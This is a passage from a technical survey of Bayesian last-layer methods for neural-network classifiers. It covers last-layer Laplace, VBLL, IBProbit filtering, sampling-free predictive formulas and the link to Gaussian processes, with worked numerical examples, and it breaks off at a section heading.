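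The smallest example has two classes, A and B, and one feature φ. A two-class softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single weight w is enough. The probability of A is s(wφ), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the logistic function. Suppose the training data are one example of A with φ = 1 and one of B with φ = −1. Each label then has probability s(w), so with a standard normal prior on w, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−w²/2) s(w)². Numerical integration gives a mean of 0.704 and a variance of 0.717.

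A grid works for one weight, but a network with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights in its last layer. With ten points per weight, the grid would need 10⁵¹²⁰ evaluations.

### Last-layer Laplace

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior, as MacKay did for whole networks in 1992. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, applied it to the last layer alone. Ordinary training with weight decay already finds the weights ŵ at the peak. The slope there is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion of the log posterior leaves only a constant and a quadratic term, which is the logarithm of a Gaussian. Its mean is ŵ, and its inverse covariance is the curvature at ŵ. For two classes and a prior variance α,

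S⁻¹ = I/α + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the trained network gives to class A for example i. This is the regression formula with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in place of 1/σ². An example that the network finds ambiguous (pᵢ = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25, and an example that it classifies with near certainty has almost none.

In the two-point example with α = 1, the peak is at 0.675 and both examples have pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.224. The inverse variance is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.224 = 1.447, and the variance is 0.691. The approximation's mean (0.675) and variance are close to the exact values of 0.704 and 0.717. Its mean is slightly low because the true posterior is skewed, with its mean above its peak.

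*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that approximations of this kind describe the posterior around a single peak, although a neural network's posterior has many. This matters less within the last layer, because with fixed features the log posterior is concave and has only one peak. The other peaks belong to other settings of the backbone, which every BLL leaves out.

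A more practical difficulty is the prior variance. A thousand examples with φ = 1 and pᵢ = 0.999 add only about 1 to the inverse variance, while in regression with σ² = 1 they would add 1,000. If a network classifies nearly all its training data with high confidence, its posterior therefore stays close to the prior in many directions, and α largely determines how uncertain the network is. Since α is needed only after training, users can tune it separately from the weight decay.

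Researchers disagree about how to tune it. Jordahn and colleagues chose the value that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that this is inadequate for inputs far from the training data, because the validation data lie close to the training data. They tuned for both high probability on validation labels and high uncertainty on images of random noise. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) prefer the marginal likelihood, which needs no validation set. It can be estimated from the Gaussian, because the area under a Gaussian has a formula. In the two-point example, the estimated log marginal likelihood is −1.236 and the exact value is −1.226.

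With more than two classes, the weights of different classes are correlated, because raising one class's probability lowers the others. The part of the inverse covariance that links classes k and l is

−Σᵢ pᵢₖ pᵢₗ φᵢφᵢᵀ when k ≠ l, and I/α + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ when k = l.

The complete matrix has Kd rows and Kd columns. With 10 classes and 512 features, it has about 26 million entries and takes up 105 megabytes. With 1,000 classes and 1,280 features, it has 1.6 trillion entries and takes up 6.6 terabytes.

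The usual remedy is a Kronecker factorisation, which replaces the sum over examples with the product of two small matrices, a d × d matrix describing the features and a K × K matrix describing the class probabilities. This treats the features and class probabilities as unrelated across examples, although in practice some kinds of input are harder to classify than others. Keeping only the diagonal takes less computation, but Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal versions performed much worse. They made the last-layer Kronecker version the default in their library, laplace. Jordahn and colleagues used the full matrix where they could and the diagonal for their larger models.

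Fitting takes one pass through the training data and a matrix inversion. Kristiadi and colleagues measured 23 seconds for the last layer of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 78 seconds for a Kronecker approximation over all layers. The network needs no retraining, and its trained weights become the posterior mean. This is also a limitation, because any fault in those weights remains in the posterior mean.

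### Discriminative VBLL

The variational approach from the regression case also works here, but it needs one more approximation. Harrison and colleagues give each class's weight vector a Gaussian with mean w̄ₖ and covariance Sₖ, and treat the classes as independent. The product of these Gaussians is q(W), where W contains all the weight vectors.

As in regression, Jensen's inequality first gives

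log p(Y) ≥ Σᵢ E_q[ w_yᵀφᵢ − log Σₖ exp(wₖᵀφᵢ) ] − KL(q‖p),

where Y stands for all the training labels. The average of the first term is w̄_yᵀφᵢ. The average of the log-sum-exp has no closed form, so Harrison and colleagues use Jensen's inequality again:

E_q[ log Σₖ exp(wₖᵀφᵢ) ] ≤ log Σₖ E_q[ exp(wₖᵀφᵢ) ].

The averages on the right do have a formula. The score wₖᵀφᵢ is Gaussian, and the average of exp(z) for a Gaussian z is exp(mean + ½ variance). With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for example, the average is 1.65, although exp(0) is 1. Substituting this formula gives the objective:

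(1/N) log p(Y) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ [ w̄_yᵀφᵢ − log Σₖ exp( w̄ₖᵀφᵢ + ½ φᵢᵀSₖφᵢ ) ] − KL(q‖p)/N.

Without the half-variance, the part in square brackets would be the log-likelihood that ordinary classifiers maximise. The sum over examples again suits mini-batches, and training needs no random draws of the weights. Harrison and colleagues also allow Gaussian noise in each score, for example to model wrong labels, and add its variance to φᵢᵀSₖφᵢ inside the exponent.

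Both uses of Jensen's inequality loosen the bound. The first loosens it by the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. In regression that divergence could be zero, but here q is Gaussian and independent across classes, while the true posterior is neither. The second loosens the bound further whenever the scores are uncertain, even if q is accurate. Suppose the true class has a mean score of 2, the only other class has a mean score of 0, and each score has an independent variance of 1. An ordinary network with these mean scores has a loss of 0.127. Averaging the loss over the uncertain scores gives 0.241, but the VBLL formula gives 0.627.

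Much of this excess arises because the formula includes the variance of shifts that change both scores by the same amount, which leave the probabilities unchanged. When every class has variance v, the formula adds exactly v/2 to the loss, even for an example that the model classifies with near certainty.

The loose bound also affects the covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to Sₖ to zero gives

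Sₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ p̃ᵢₖ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where p̃ᵢₖ is the softmax probability after adding half the variance to each score. Without the second use of Jensen's inequality, the weight on each example would be the average of pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) under q, which can never exceed 0.25. Here it can approach 1. An example of class k with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.99 under this objective and about 0.01 under last-layer Laplace. For the same features and prior, discriminative VBLL can therefore be much more certain about the weights of a class in the directions of its own training examples.

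Harrison and colleagues accept this bias to avoid the noise that random draws would add to training. They chose this bound for its simplicity, although tighter closed-form bounds exist. Unlike in last-layer Laplace, the posterior is available throughout training, so it can influence the features. The objective also works with a frozen backbone.

With K classes and d features, storing a dense covariance for every class takes K × d(d + 1)/2 numbers, and the computation for each example grows as Kd². For 1,000 classes and 1,280 features, that is 820 million numbers, so large problems usually require diagonal covariances. *probly* (2026), a paper on an uncertainty-estimation library, used dense covariances for CIFAR-10 and tabular data, but diagonal ones for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The extra training time is small when the backbone accounts for most of the computation. In Harrison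 and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.338 seconds, compared with 0.321 for the ordinary network.

### Generative VBLL

Harrison and colleagues propose both discriminative and generative VBLL classifiers. The discriminative version can express uncertainty only around decision boundaries that are linear in the features. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises VBLL classifiers in general for this limit, but the generative version has curved boundaries. It models how the features of each class are distributed, then uses Bayes' rule to find the class.

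The model assumes that the features of class k are Gaussian with mean μₖ and a covariance C that all classes share. The uncertain quantities are now the class means instead of the weights, and the posterior for μₖ is a Gaussian with mean μ̄ₖ and covariance Sₖ. Averaging over the uncertain mean makes the distribution wider, so a new input of class k has features with distribution N(μ̄ₖ, C + Sₖ). Let nₖ be the number of training examples of class k plus a small prior count. The score of class k is then

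log nₖ − ½ (φ − μ̄ₖ)ᵀ(C + Sₖ)⁻¹(φ − μ̄ₖ) − ½ log det(C + Sₖ),

and a softmax over these scores gives the class probabilities exactly, without random draws.

The class boundaries are curved because some class means are estimated more precisely than others. If every class had the same Sₖ, the terms quadratic in φ would cancel between classes and the boundaries would be linear. For example, suppose there is one feature, C = 1, and two classes that will be equally common in use. Class A has thousands of training examples and a mean of 0, so its S is close to 0. Class B has a mean of 3 and S = 1, which is roughly what one example would give under a wide prior. The model predicts B for features above 1.40, slightly below the midpoint of 1.5. It also predicts B below −7.40, on the far side of A, because B's wider distribution has a higher density there.

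To train the model, Harrison and colleagues maximise a bound whose contribution from example i is, apart from terms that depend only on the class counts,

log N(φᵢ | μ̄_y, C) − ½ tr(C⁻¹S_y) − log Σₖ nₖ N(φᵢ | μ̄ₖ, C + Sₖ).

The first two terms are the exact average log density of the features under the true class. The last term is the log density under all classes together, so training favours features that are probable for the true class and improbable for the others. As in the discriminative version, the bound is not tight because it uses Jensen's inequality a second time. The objective also includes the KL divergence between the posterior and prior of the class means.

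Computing the last term requires the inverse and determinant of C + Sₖ for every class, and the computation for each grows as d³ if the matrix is dense. Harrison and colleagues know of no practical shortcut, so they make C and every Sₖ diagonal. The computation then grows only as Kd, but the model ignores correlations between features within a class. Their training step took 0.364 seconds on the same CIFAR-10 test, 13% longer than the ordinary network's.

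One advantage is that the class frequencies are explicit, so if a disease is ten times as common in a new hospital as in the training data, the user can change nₖ without retraining. The main risk is the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cluster. Joint training can shape the features to fit this assumption, but training a backbone with an ordinary softmax does not require them to fit it. This may explain why generative VBLL performed much worse in tests with a frozen backbone.

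### IBProbit

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradient descent in the last layer. Its method, IBProbit, replaces the choice among K classes with K separate yes-or-no questions about whether the input belongs to each class. Each question has its own probit model, with the probability of "yes" given by G(wₖᵀφ), where G is again the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian.

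The separate models can give contradictory answers. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.84, 0.50 and 0.16. The probability of "yes" for the first class and "no" for the other two is 0.84 × 0.50 × 0.84 = 0.354. The corresponding probabilities for the second and third classes are 0.067 and 0.013. The three add up to 0.433, and the remaining 0.567 is the probability that no class or more than one class gets a "yes". Dividing each of the three by 0.433 gives class probabilities that sum to 1, which are 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03.

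This division also justifies using the separate models for inference. The divisor is below 1, so dividing by it always raises the probability of the observed label. Any lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the separate models is therefore also a lower bound on that of the proper classifier. The idea comes from *Easy Variational Inference for Categorical Models via an Independent Binary Approximation* (Wojnowicz, Aeron and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to problems with thousands of categories. The method reached a given quality of prediction faster than two standard general-purpose methods, one variational and one based on sampling.

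The probit is convenient because we can treat each answer as the sign of a hidden number tₖ = wₖᵀφ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The answer is "yes" when tₖ is positive. If we could observe tₖ, finding wₖ would be ordinary Bayesian linear regression. We see only its sign, so the method alternates between estimating the hidden numbers and solving the regression.

Given current means w̄ₖ, let a = w̄ₖᵀφᵢ, and let g be the density of a standard Gaussian. The hidden number has a Gaussian distribution around a, truncated to the positive side for "yes" and the negative side for "no". Its expected value is

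a + g(a)/G(a) for "yes", and a − g(a)/G(−a) for "no".

Let t̄ₖ contain these values for all examples. The regression step is then

S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ and w̄ₖ = S(S₀⁻¹w̄ₖ⁰ + Φᵀt̄ₖ),

where w̄ₖ⁰ and S₀ are the mean and covariance before the new data. S contains only features, with no labels, so one matrix serves all K classes.

In the two-point example, starting from w̄ = 0, the expected hidden numbers are 0.798 and −0.798. The inverse variance is 1 + 2 = 3, so the new mean is (0.798 + 0.798)/3 = 0.532. Repeating the two steps gives means of 0.683, 0.735 and 0.754, converging to 0.765. Marković and colleagues reach the same answer in fewer steps by rescaling all the scores together at each iteration.

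The exact posterior for this probit example has a mean of 0.846 and a variance of 0.559, but the method gives a variance of 0.333. This variance is too small because S is the covariance we would have if we had observed the hidden numbers, which contain more information than yes-or-no answers. The method's mean converges to the peak of the posterior, as in last-layer Laplace.

The method is fast because the classes share a covariance. Pólya–Gamma augmentation also gives closed-form updates, but it needs a separate matrix inversion for each class at every iteration. With 1,000 classes and 32 iterations, it would need 32,000 inversions per mini-batch, while IBProbit needs two matrix factorisations. The computation for these factorisations grows as d³, and the remaining computation grows in proportion to K.

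The disadvantage is that a class with ten examples has the same covariance as one with ten thousand. Marković and colleagues acknowledge that this may not restrain the weights of rare classes enough when the data are severely imbalanced.

### Filtering and process noise

IBProbit processes the data in mini-batches and uses the posterior from each one as the prior for the next. Before each update, it assumes that the correct weights have moved slightly at random. This random movement is called process noise, and the procedure resembles a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. With process noise of variance τ, the steps for each mini-batch are:

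1. Add τ to every diagonal entry of the covariance and leave the means unchanged.
2. Compute the mini-batch's features and add their ΦᵀΦ to the inverse covariance.
3. Alternate between the expected hidden numbers and the means for a fixed number of iterations.
4. Keep the new means and covariance as the starting point for the next mini-batch.

Without step 1, the covariance would shrink towards zero. For example, if each mini-batch adds 100 to the inverse variance of a single weight, a variance that starts at 1 would fall to about 0.00001 after 1,000 mini-batches. With τ = 0.0001, the variance instead settles at 0.00095, where step 1 adds as much variance as step 2 removes. When τ is small, this value is close to √(τ/λ), where λ is the inverse variance that each mini-batch adds.

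Process noise is useful when the backbone is also being trained, by ordinary gradient descent, because its features keep changing and old evidence about the last layer goes out of date. Marković and colleagues argue that it is also useful with a frozen backbone, because confidence would otherwise keep growing with the amount of data processed.

But a posterior should narrow as new data arrive, so that growth is not an error in itself. The problem in their frozen-backbone experiments is that the filter passed through the same training set repeatedly without resetting the posterior, so it counted each example many times. With mini-batches of 128, the 30,000 training steps would be more than 3,700 passes through their smallest training set, which had 1,020 images. Process noise limits the resulting overconfidence, but the final covariance depends on τ and is not the posterior covariance for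 a single copy of the data.

Process noise also makes the filter discount older mini-batches. In the example above, the newest mini-batch has a weight of 9.5% in the mean, so the filter's memory is about ten mini-batches long. Raising τ raises the floor but shortens the memory, and the two can't be set separately. The last layer has no learning rate in the usual sense, but τ has much the same effect and also needs tuning. Marković and colleagues recommend dividing τ by four when the number of training steps doubles. If τ stays the same, the last layer can get worse late in a long run. They derived the division rule from the filter's long-run behaviour and tested it on only one backbone.

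### Cost and requirements compared

The next table shows how many values are needed to store the uncertainty, in addition to the means. The last column is for K = 1,000 classes and d = 1,280 features. IBProbit's storage does not depend on K, so it is smaller than a diagonal VBLL's only when K exceeds about d/2. On a task with 37 breeds of cats and dogs, IBProbit needed 17 times as many values as a diagonal VBLL, although both amounts were tiny compared with the size of the backbone.

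| Method | Gradient descent for the last layer? | Works on a trained network? | Storage for uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, complete matrix | Only in the original training | Yes | Kd(Kd + 1)/2 | 819 billion |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | Only in the original training | Yes | d(d + 1)/2 + K(K + 1)/2 | 1.3 million |
| Discriminative VBLL, dense | Yes | Yes | Kd(d + 1)/2 | 820 million |
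| Discriminative VBLL, diagonal | Yes | Yes | Kd | 1.3 million |
| Generative VBLL, diagonal | Yes | Yes, but with poor results | Kd + d | 1.3 million |
| IBProbit | No | Yes | d(d + 1)/2 | 0.8 million |

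## How does the posterior become class probabilities without sampling?

Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so a Gaussian posterior over the last-layer weights gives Gaussian scores for any new input. The score of class k has mean mₖ = w̄ₖᵀφ and variance vₖ = φᵀSₖφ, where φ is the feature vector and w̄ₖ and Sₖ are the mean and covariance of that class's weights. This step is exact for a last layer. Daxberger and colleagues explain that a posterior over all the layers would first need a linear approximation of the network.

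The model must then average the class probabilities over these uncertain scores, but this average has no exact formula for either the softmax or the logistic function. The most general method is to draw scores at random, convert each draw into probabilities and take the mean. Several approximate formulas avoid this sampling, but they differ in accuracy and in how much of the covariance they use.

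### Two classes and the probit approximation

With two classes, let a be the difference between the scores, with mean m and variance v. The probability of class A is the average of s(a), where s is the logistic function. The probit approximation replaces s with the cumulative distribution G of a standard Gaussian, which has almost the same shape and does have an exact average:

1. At zero, the slope of s is 1/4 and the slope of G is 1/√(2π). Stretching G to match gives s(a) ≈ G(λa), with λ = √(π/8), or about 0.627.
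2. G(λa) is the probability that a standard Gaussian Z is below λa, or equivalently that Z/λ − a is below zero. Since a is also Gaussian, Z/λ − a is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1/λ² + v. The average of G(λa) is therefore exactly G(λm/√(1 + λ²v)).
3. Converting G back to s gives

P(A) ≈ s( m/√(1 + πv/8) ).

Suppose m = 2 and v = 4. An ordinary network would output s(2) = 0.88, without using the variance. The formula divides m by 1.60 to get 1.25, which lowers the confidence to 0.777. Numerical integration gives 0.775. The confidence falls because the logistic curve flattens at the top. Raising the score one standard deviation above the mean increases the probability from 0.88 to only 0.98, while lowering it by the same amount reduces the probability to 0.50.

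Step 3 is optional because G is easy to compute, but Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) found in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that this step improves the approximation. In this example, stopping after step 2 would give 0.783.

The approximation is less accurate for small probabilities. With m = −6 and v = 4, an ordinary network outputs 0.0025, the exact average is 0.0142 and the formula gives 0.0232. An error of 0.009 hardly affects calibration scores, but it matters if a doctor orders a test whenever the probability of a disease exceeds 2%.

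### More than two classes

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, extend the formula by rewriting the softmax as a set of two-class comparisons. For K classes with scores zₖ,

softmaxₖ(z) = 1 / ( 2 − K + Σ_{i≠k} 1/s(zₖ − zᵢ) ).

The mean-field approximation replaces each s(zₖ − zᵢ) with its average, calculated using the probit formula, as if the comparisons could be averaged separately. The resulting class probabilities may not sum to one, so a final step divides each one by their total.

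Lu and colleagues give three versions, each with a different variance for zₖ − zᵢ. The simplest uses only vₖ. Another uses vₖ + vᵢ, which is correct if the scores are independent. The most complete uses vₖ + vᵢ − 2cₖᵢ, where cₖᵢ is the covariance of the two scores.

The covariance between class scores can matter a great deal. Suppose 43 training examples all have a single feature φ = 1, with 38 in class A and 5 in class B, and the prior variance is 10. Last-layer Laplace gives mean scores of about 1 for A and −1 for B. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data don't constrain such shifts, which keep their prior variance. As a result, each score has a variance of 5.06, but their covariance is 4.95, so their difference is known quite precisely.

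| Variance used for the difference | Value | Probability of A at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| vₖ only | 5.06 | 0.76 |
| vₖ + vᵢ | 10.11 | 0.71 |
| vₖ + vᵢ − 2cₖᵢ | 0.22 | 0.87 |

The observed frequency is 38/43, or 0.88, so the first two versions are badly underconfident here. Sampling the two scores independently would be equally wrong. Lowering the prior variance on validation data can hide the error, because it also reduces the variance of the shared shift.

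The covariance may matter less far from the training data, because if an input's features point in directions that the training data do not cover, the scores keep their independent priors and cₖᵢ is close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their three versions detected unfamiliar images equally well.

Mucsányi and colleagues use a simpler mean-field formula, which divides each score by √(1 + πvₖ/8), where vₖ is the variance of that class's score, and then applies one softmax. This matches the simplest version of Lu and colleagues when all the variances are equal, but otherwise it can change the predicted class. For two independent scores with means 2 and 1.8 and variances 3 and 0, the exact average gives the first class a probability of about 0.53. Dividing each score separately gives 1.36 and 1.8, so the predicted class becomes the second.

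### The Laplace bridge

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, so it can show whether a 50–50 prediction comes from noisy outcomes or from a lack of data, which a single list can't. It has one positive parameter γₖ per class. The mean probability of class k is γₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means less uncertainty about the probabilities.

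The Laplace bridge converts Gaussian scores directly into Dirichlet parameters:

γₖ = (1/vₖ) · ( 1 − 2/K + (exp(mₖ)/K²) Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ) ).

*Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) introduced the Laplace bridge to Bayesian neural networks by inverting a transformation that MacKay published in 1998.

The bridge's mean can be a poor estimate of the class probabilities. For two independent scores with means 1 and −1 and variances of 2, the difference again has mean 2 and variance 4, so the correct probability is 0.775. The bridge gives γ = (1.05, 0.14), whose mean for the first class is 0.88. An ordinary network gives the same probability, so in this example the variance has affected only the spread of the Dirichlet.

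Mucsányi and colleagues test a version that first rescales the scores according to their total variance. In this example, it gives a confidence of 0.73. But if both variances were 0.02, the rescaling would multiply the scores by five and raise the confidence above 0.9999, when the correct value is about 0.88.

### Output functions with easier averages

Another approach is to change the model so that its average is easier to compute. Mucsányi and colleagues replace the exponential in the softmax with G or the logistic function. With G, the probability of class k is G(zₖ) divided by the sum of G(zⱼ) over all classes. The average of each G(zₖ) is exactly G(mₖ/√(1 + vₖ)), and dividing these averages by their sum gives the approximate class probabilities. For example, with mean scores of 2, −2 and −2, raising each variance from 0 to 3 lowers the first class's probability from 0.96 to 0.73.

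The only approximation is to treat the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which is exact when the denominator does not vary. Mucsányi and colleagues train each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This pushes one output towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so their sum, which is the denominator, tends to stay near 1.

The same approach fails for the softmax. Averaging exp(zₖ) adds half the variance to the score, so a class gains probability when its score becomes more uncertain. If all the variances are equal, they cancel, leaving the ordinary softmax. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the denominator grew into the billions during training.

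This explains why discriminative VBLL can train without sampling but has no matching formula for prediction. Its training bound contains the same exponential averages. The probabilities implied by the bound add up to less than one, and dividing them by their sum gives the ordinary softmax, which does not depend on the uncertainty.

Generative VBLL does not need to average a softmax, because it averages each class's feature density over the uncertain class mean before comparing the classes. In the earlier example with class means of 0 and 3, a feature value of 2 gives class B a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.82 if B's mean were known exactly.

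### A temperature for each input

IBProbit also averages G exactly. All its classes share one covariance S, so every score has the same denominator:

average of G(wₖᵀφ) = G( w̄ₖᵀφ / T(φ) ), where T(φ) = √(1 + φᵀSφ + τ‖φ‖²).

The last term comes from the process noise τ, which the filter adds before using the posterior. It makes T larger for inputs with large features, whatever their direction.

To get class probabilities, Marković and colleagues compute the ratio G(aₖ)/G(−aₖ) for each class from the rescaled scores aₖ = w̄ₖᵀφ/T(φ), then divide each ratio by the sum of the ratios. This step is an approximation because it puts the rescaled scores into the class formula instead of averaging the whole formula over the posterior.

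The denominator T(φ) acts as a temperature. For example, a familiar input with a variance of 0.1 and an unfamiliar input with a variance of 3 could both have mean scores of 1, 0 and −1.

| Input | T | Rescaled scores | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Familiar | 1.05 | 0.95, 0, −0.95 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 |

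Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case in which T is the same for every input. It would give the familiar and unfamiliar inputs identical probabilities, because their mean scores are identical. A constant T can correct a network's average overconfidence, but it doesn't adjust for how well the training data cover a particular input.

Dividing the scores by T(φ) keeps them in the same order, as ordinary temperature scaling does, and G(a)/G(−a) always increases with a. The predicted class therefore stays the same, and only the gaps between the probabilities shrink. For this reason, Marković and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy between IBProbit and other methods to IBProbit's mean weights, not to its predictive variance.

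### What "sampling-free" covers

The models differ in where they avoid random draws.

| Model | Random draws to fit the last layer? | Random draws to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian regression | No | No, the formula is exact |
| Last-layer Laplace classifier | No | Optional; the formulas are approximate |
| Discriminative VBLL | No | Yes, in the published method |
| Generative VBLL | No | No, the formula is exact for the fitted posterior |
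| IBProbit | No | No, but the class probabilities are approximate |

Harrison and colleagues describe VBLL as sampling-free, which is accurate for training, but the discriminative version makes predictions using what they call "inexpensive last layer sampling". The backbone, which accounts for most of the computation, runs only once per input. To avoid sampling altogether, users could apply the mean-field formula with vₖ + vᵢ, since discriminative VBLL treats the weights of different classes as independent.

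### Closed forms compared with sampling

Sampling also introduces error. In the two-class example with m = 2 and v = 4, the probabilities from individual draws have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.025. The probit formula's error is 0.0016, and reducing the standard error to that level would take about 23,000 draws. However, more draws always reduce the sampling error, while the formula's error is fixed.

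Mucsányi and colleagues compared several formulas on ImageNet with a reference computed from 10,000 draws. The average KL divergence from the reference was 0.006 for the models based on G or the logistic function, 0.033 for the softmax with the mean-field formula, and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge.

For last-layer Laplace models, they also compared the calibration of formula-based and sampling-based predictions from the same fitted model. The table gives the ECE.

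| Dataset and output function | Formula | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, logistic | 0.0101 | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| ImageNet, G | 0.0114 | 0.0112 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |
| CIFAR-10, G | 0.0074 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax with mean-field formula | 0.0121 | 0.0120 | 0.0096 | 0.0102 |

Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. The clear exception is the logistic model on ImageNet, where the formula had a lower ECE than sampling. Sampling noise can't explain this, because 100 and 1,000 draws gave the same ECE. The formula's error probably happened to offset some of the model's own miscalibration, so a lower ECE doesn't show that a formula computes the average more accurately. On CIFAR-10, the Laplace bridge had an ECE of 0.593.

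The results of Lu and colleagues need the same caution. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested whether its confidence could separate digits from images of letters. The AUROC rose from 0.935 with 20 draws to 0.962 with 500, and all three mean-field versions reached 0.969. Sampling was still improving, so some of the gap may have come from using too few draws. The simplest mean-field version ignores the most variance but had the lowest ECE, at 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for the two more complete versions and for sampling with 500 draws. Lu and colleagues also tuned the method's two temperatures on held-out data.

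The time saved by avoiding sampling depends on the size of the network. Mucsányi and colleagues found that for a 50-layer network with 1,000 classes, processing 256 images at a time, 100 draws took 1% of the total prediction time and 1,000 draws took 8%. For a smaller network with ten classes, processing one image at a time, even ten draws took 11%, while the mean-field formula took 3%. These timings are for scores treated as independent. Sampling correlated scores also requires factorising a K × K covariance matrix for each input, which takes time proportional to K³.

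A formula is therefore attractive for a small device or a problem with thousands of classes. Sampling from the full covariance is safer when there are few classes and their scores are strongly correlated, as in the example with 43 training points. Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025) sample this way in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, for language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They fit a Laplace approximation to one layer inside each of the model's expert subnetworks and sample using a Cholesky factor of the posterior covariance, which preserves correlations between weights. With so few possible answers, the extra draws take little computation compared with running the language model.

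## How is a Bayesian last layer related to a Gaussian process on learned features?

For regression on fixed features, a Bayesian last layer and a Gaussian process with the right kernel are the same model and make identical predictions. The model can be described in terms of uncertainty about either the weights or the function. Deep kernel learning (DKL) also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features, but uses a kernel that no finite last layer can reproduce. This makes the model more flexible but requires much more computation. Several recent methods try to keep this flexibility while using little more computation than a last layer.

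### From weights to functions

In the lecture slides *Gaussian Processes*, Wilson (2026) argues that weights matter only through the functions they produce. The slides begin with a straight line whose intercept and slope have standard normal priors, as in the three-point example. Each draw of these two weights gives one line, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over lines.

The same holds for any fixed features. Let the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance S₀, and let f(x) = wᵀφ(x). For any finite set of inputs with feature matrix Φ, the function values are Φw. A linear transformation of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so these values are jointly Gaussian, as the definition of a Gaussian process requires. Their mean is zero, and the covariance between two of them is

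k(x, x′) = E[φ(x)ᵀw wᵀφ(x′)] = φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x′).

This is the kernel, which *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) writes as the inner product of S₀^½φ(x) and S₀^½φ(x′). The prior covariance therefore has the same effect as rotating and stretching the features. With S₀ = I, the kernel is φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

The predictions must also agree, because both approaches condition the same joint Gaussian distribution on the same data. To check this in the formulas, let K = ΦS₀Φᵀ be the kernel matrix of the training inputs, φ∗ the features of a new input, and k∗ = ΦS₀φ∗ its covariances with the training inputs. The posterior covariance of the weights is S = (S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹, and

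S₀Φᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ = SΦᵀ/σ².

Multiplying both sides by S⁻¹ on the left and by K + σ²I on the right turns each into Φᵀ + ΦᵀΦS₀Φᵀ/σ², which proves the identity. The Gaussian process mean is then

k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y = φ∗ᵀSΦᵀy/σ² = w̄ᵀφ∗,

and its variance is

φ∗ᵀS₀φ∗ − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗ = φ∗ᵀ(S₀ − SΦᵀΦS₀/σ²)φ∗ = φ∗ᵀSφ∗.

The last step uses ΦᵀΦ/σ² = S⁻¹ − S₀⁻¹.

### The three-point example as a Gaussian process

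The straight-line model has the kernel 1 + zz′. For the training inputs −1, 0 and 1, the kernel matrix K has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). A prediction at z = 3 uses the covariances with the three training values, k∗ = (−2, 1, 4), and the prior variance, 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

For the mean, we add σ² = 0.25 to the diagonal of K and solve (K + σ²I)a = y with y = (−1, 0, 1). This gives a = (−4/9, 0, 4/9), so the predicted mean is k∗ᵀa = 8/9 + 16/9 = 2.67. For the variance, k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗ = 8.92, so the data reduce the variance from 10 to 1.08. The mean and variance both match the earlier calculation from the weights, although this one did not use w̄ or S.

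The log marginal likelihood is also the same. In the Gaussian process form it is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (N/2) log(2π),

which gives −0.44 − 0.30 − 2.76 = −3.50, as before.

The choice between the two forms depends on which needs less computation. The weight form inverts a d × d matrix, and the function form inverts an N × N matrix. With 512 features, the function form needs less computation for 100 training points, but the weight form needs far less for 100,000, a saving that Snoek and colleagues used in Bayesian optimisation.

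In classification, the Gaussian prior on each class's weights makes that class's score a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The softmax or probit is the same whether the model is written in terms of weights or as a Gaussian process, so the posterior needs an approximation either way. Marković and colleagues accordingly describe IBProbit as a variational approximation to deep kernel learning with a linear kernel on the features.

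### The limit on rank

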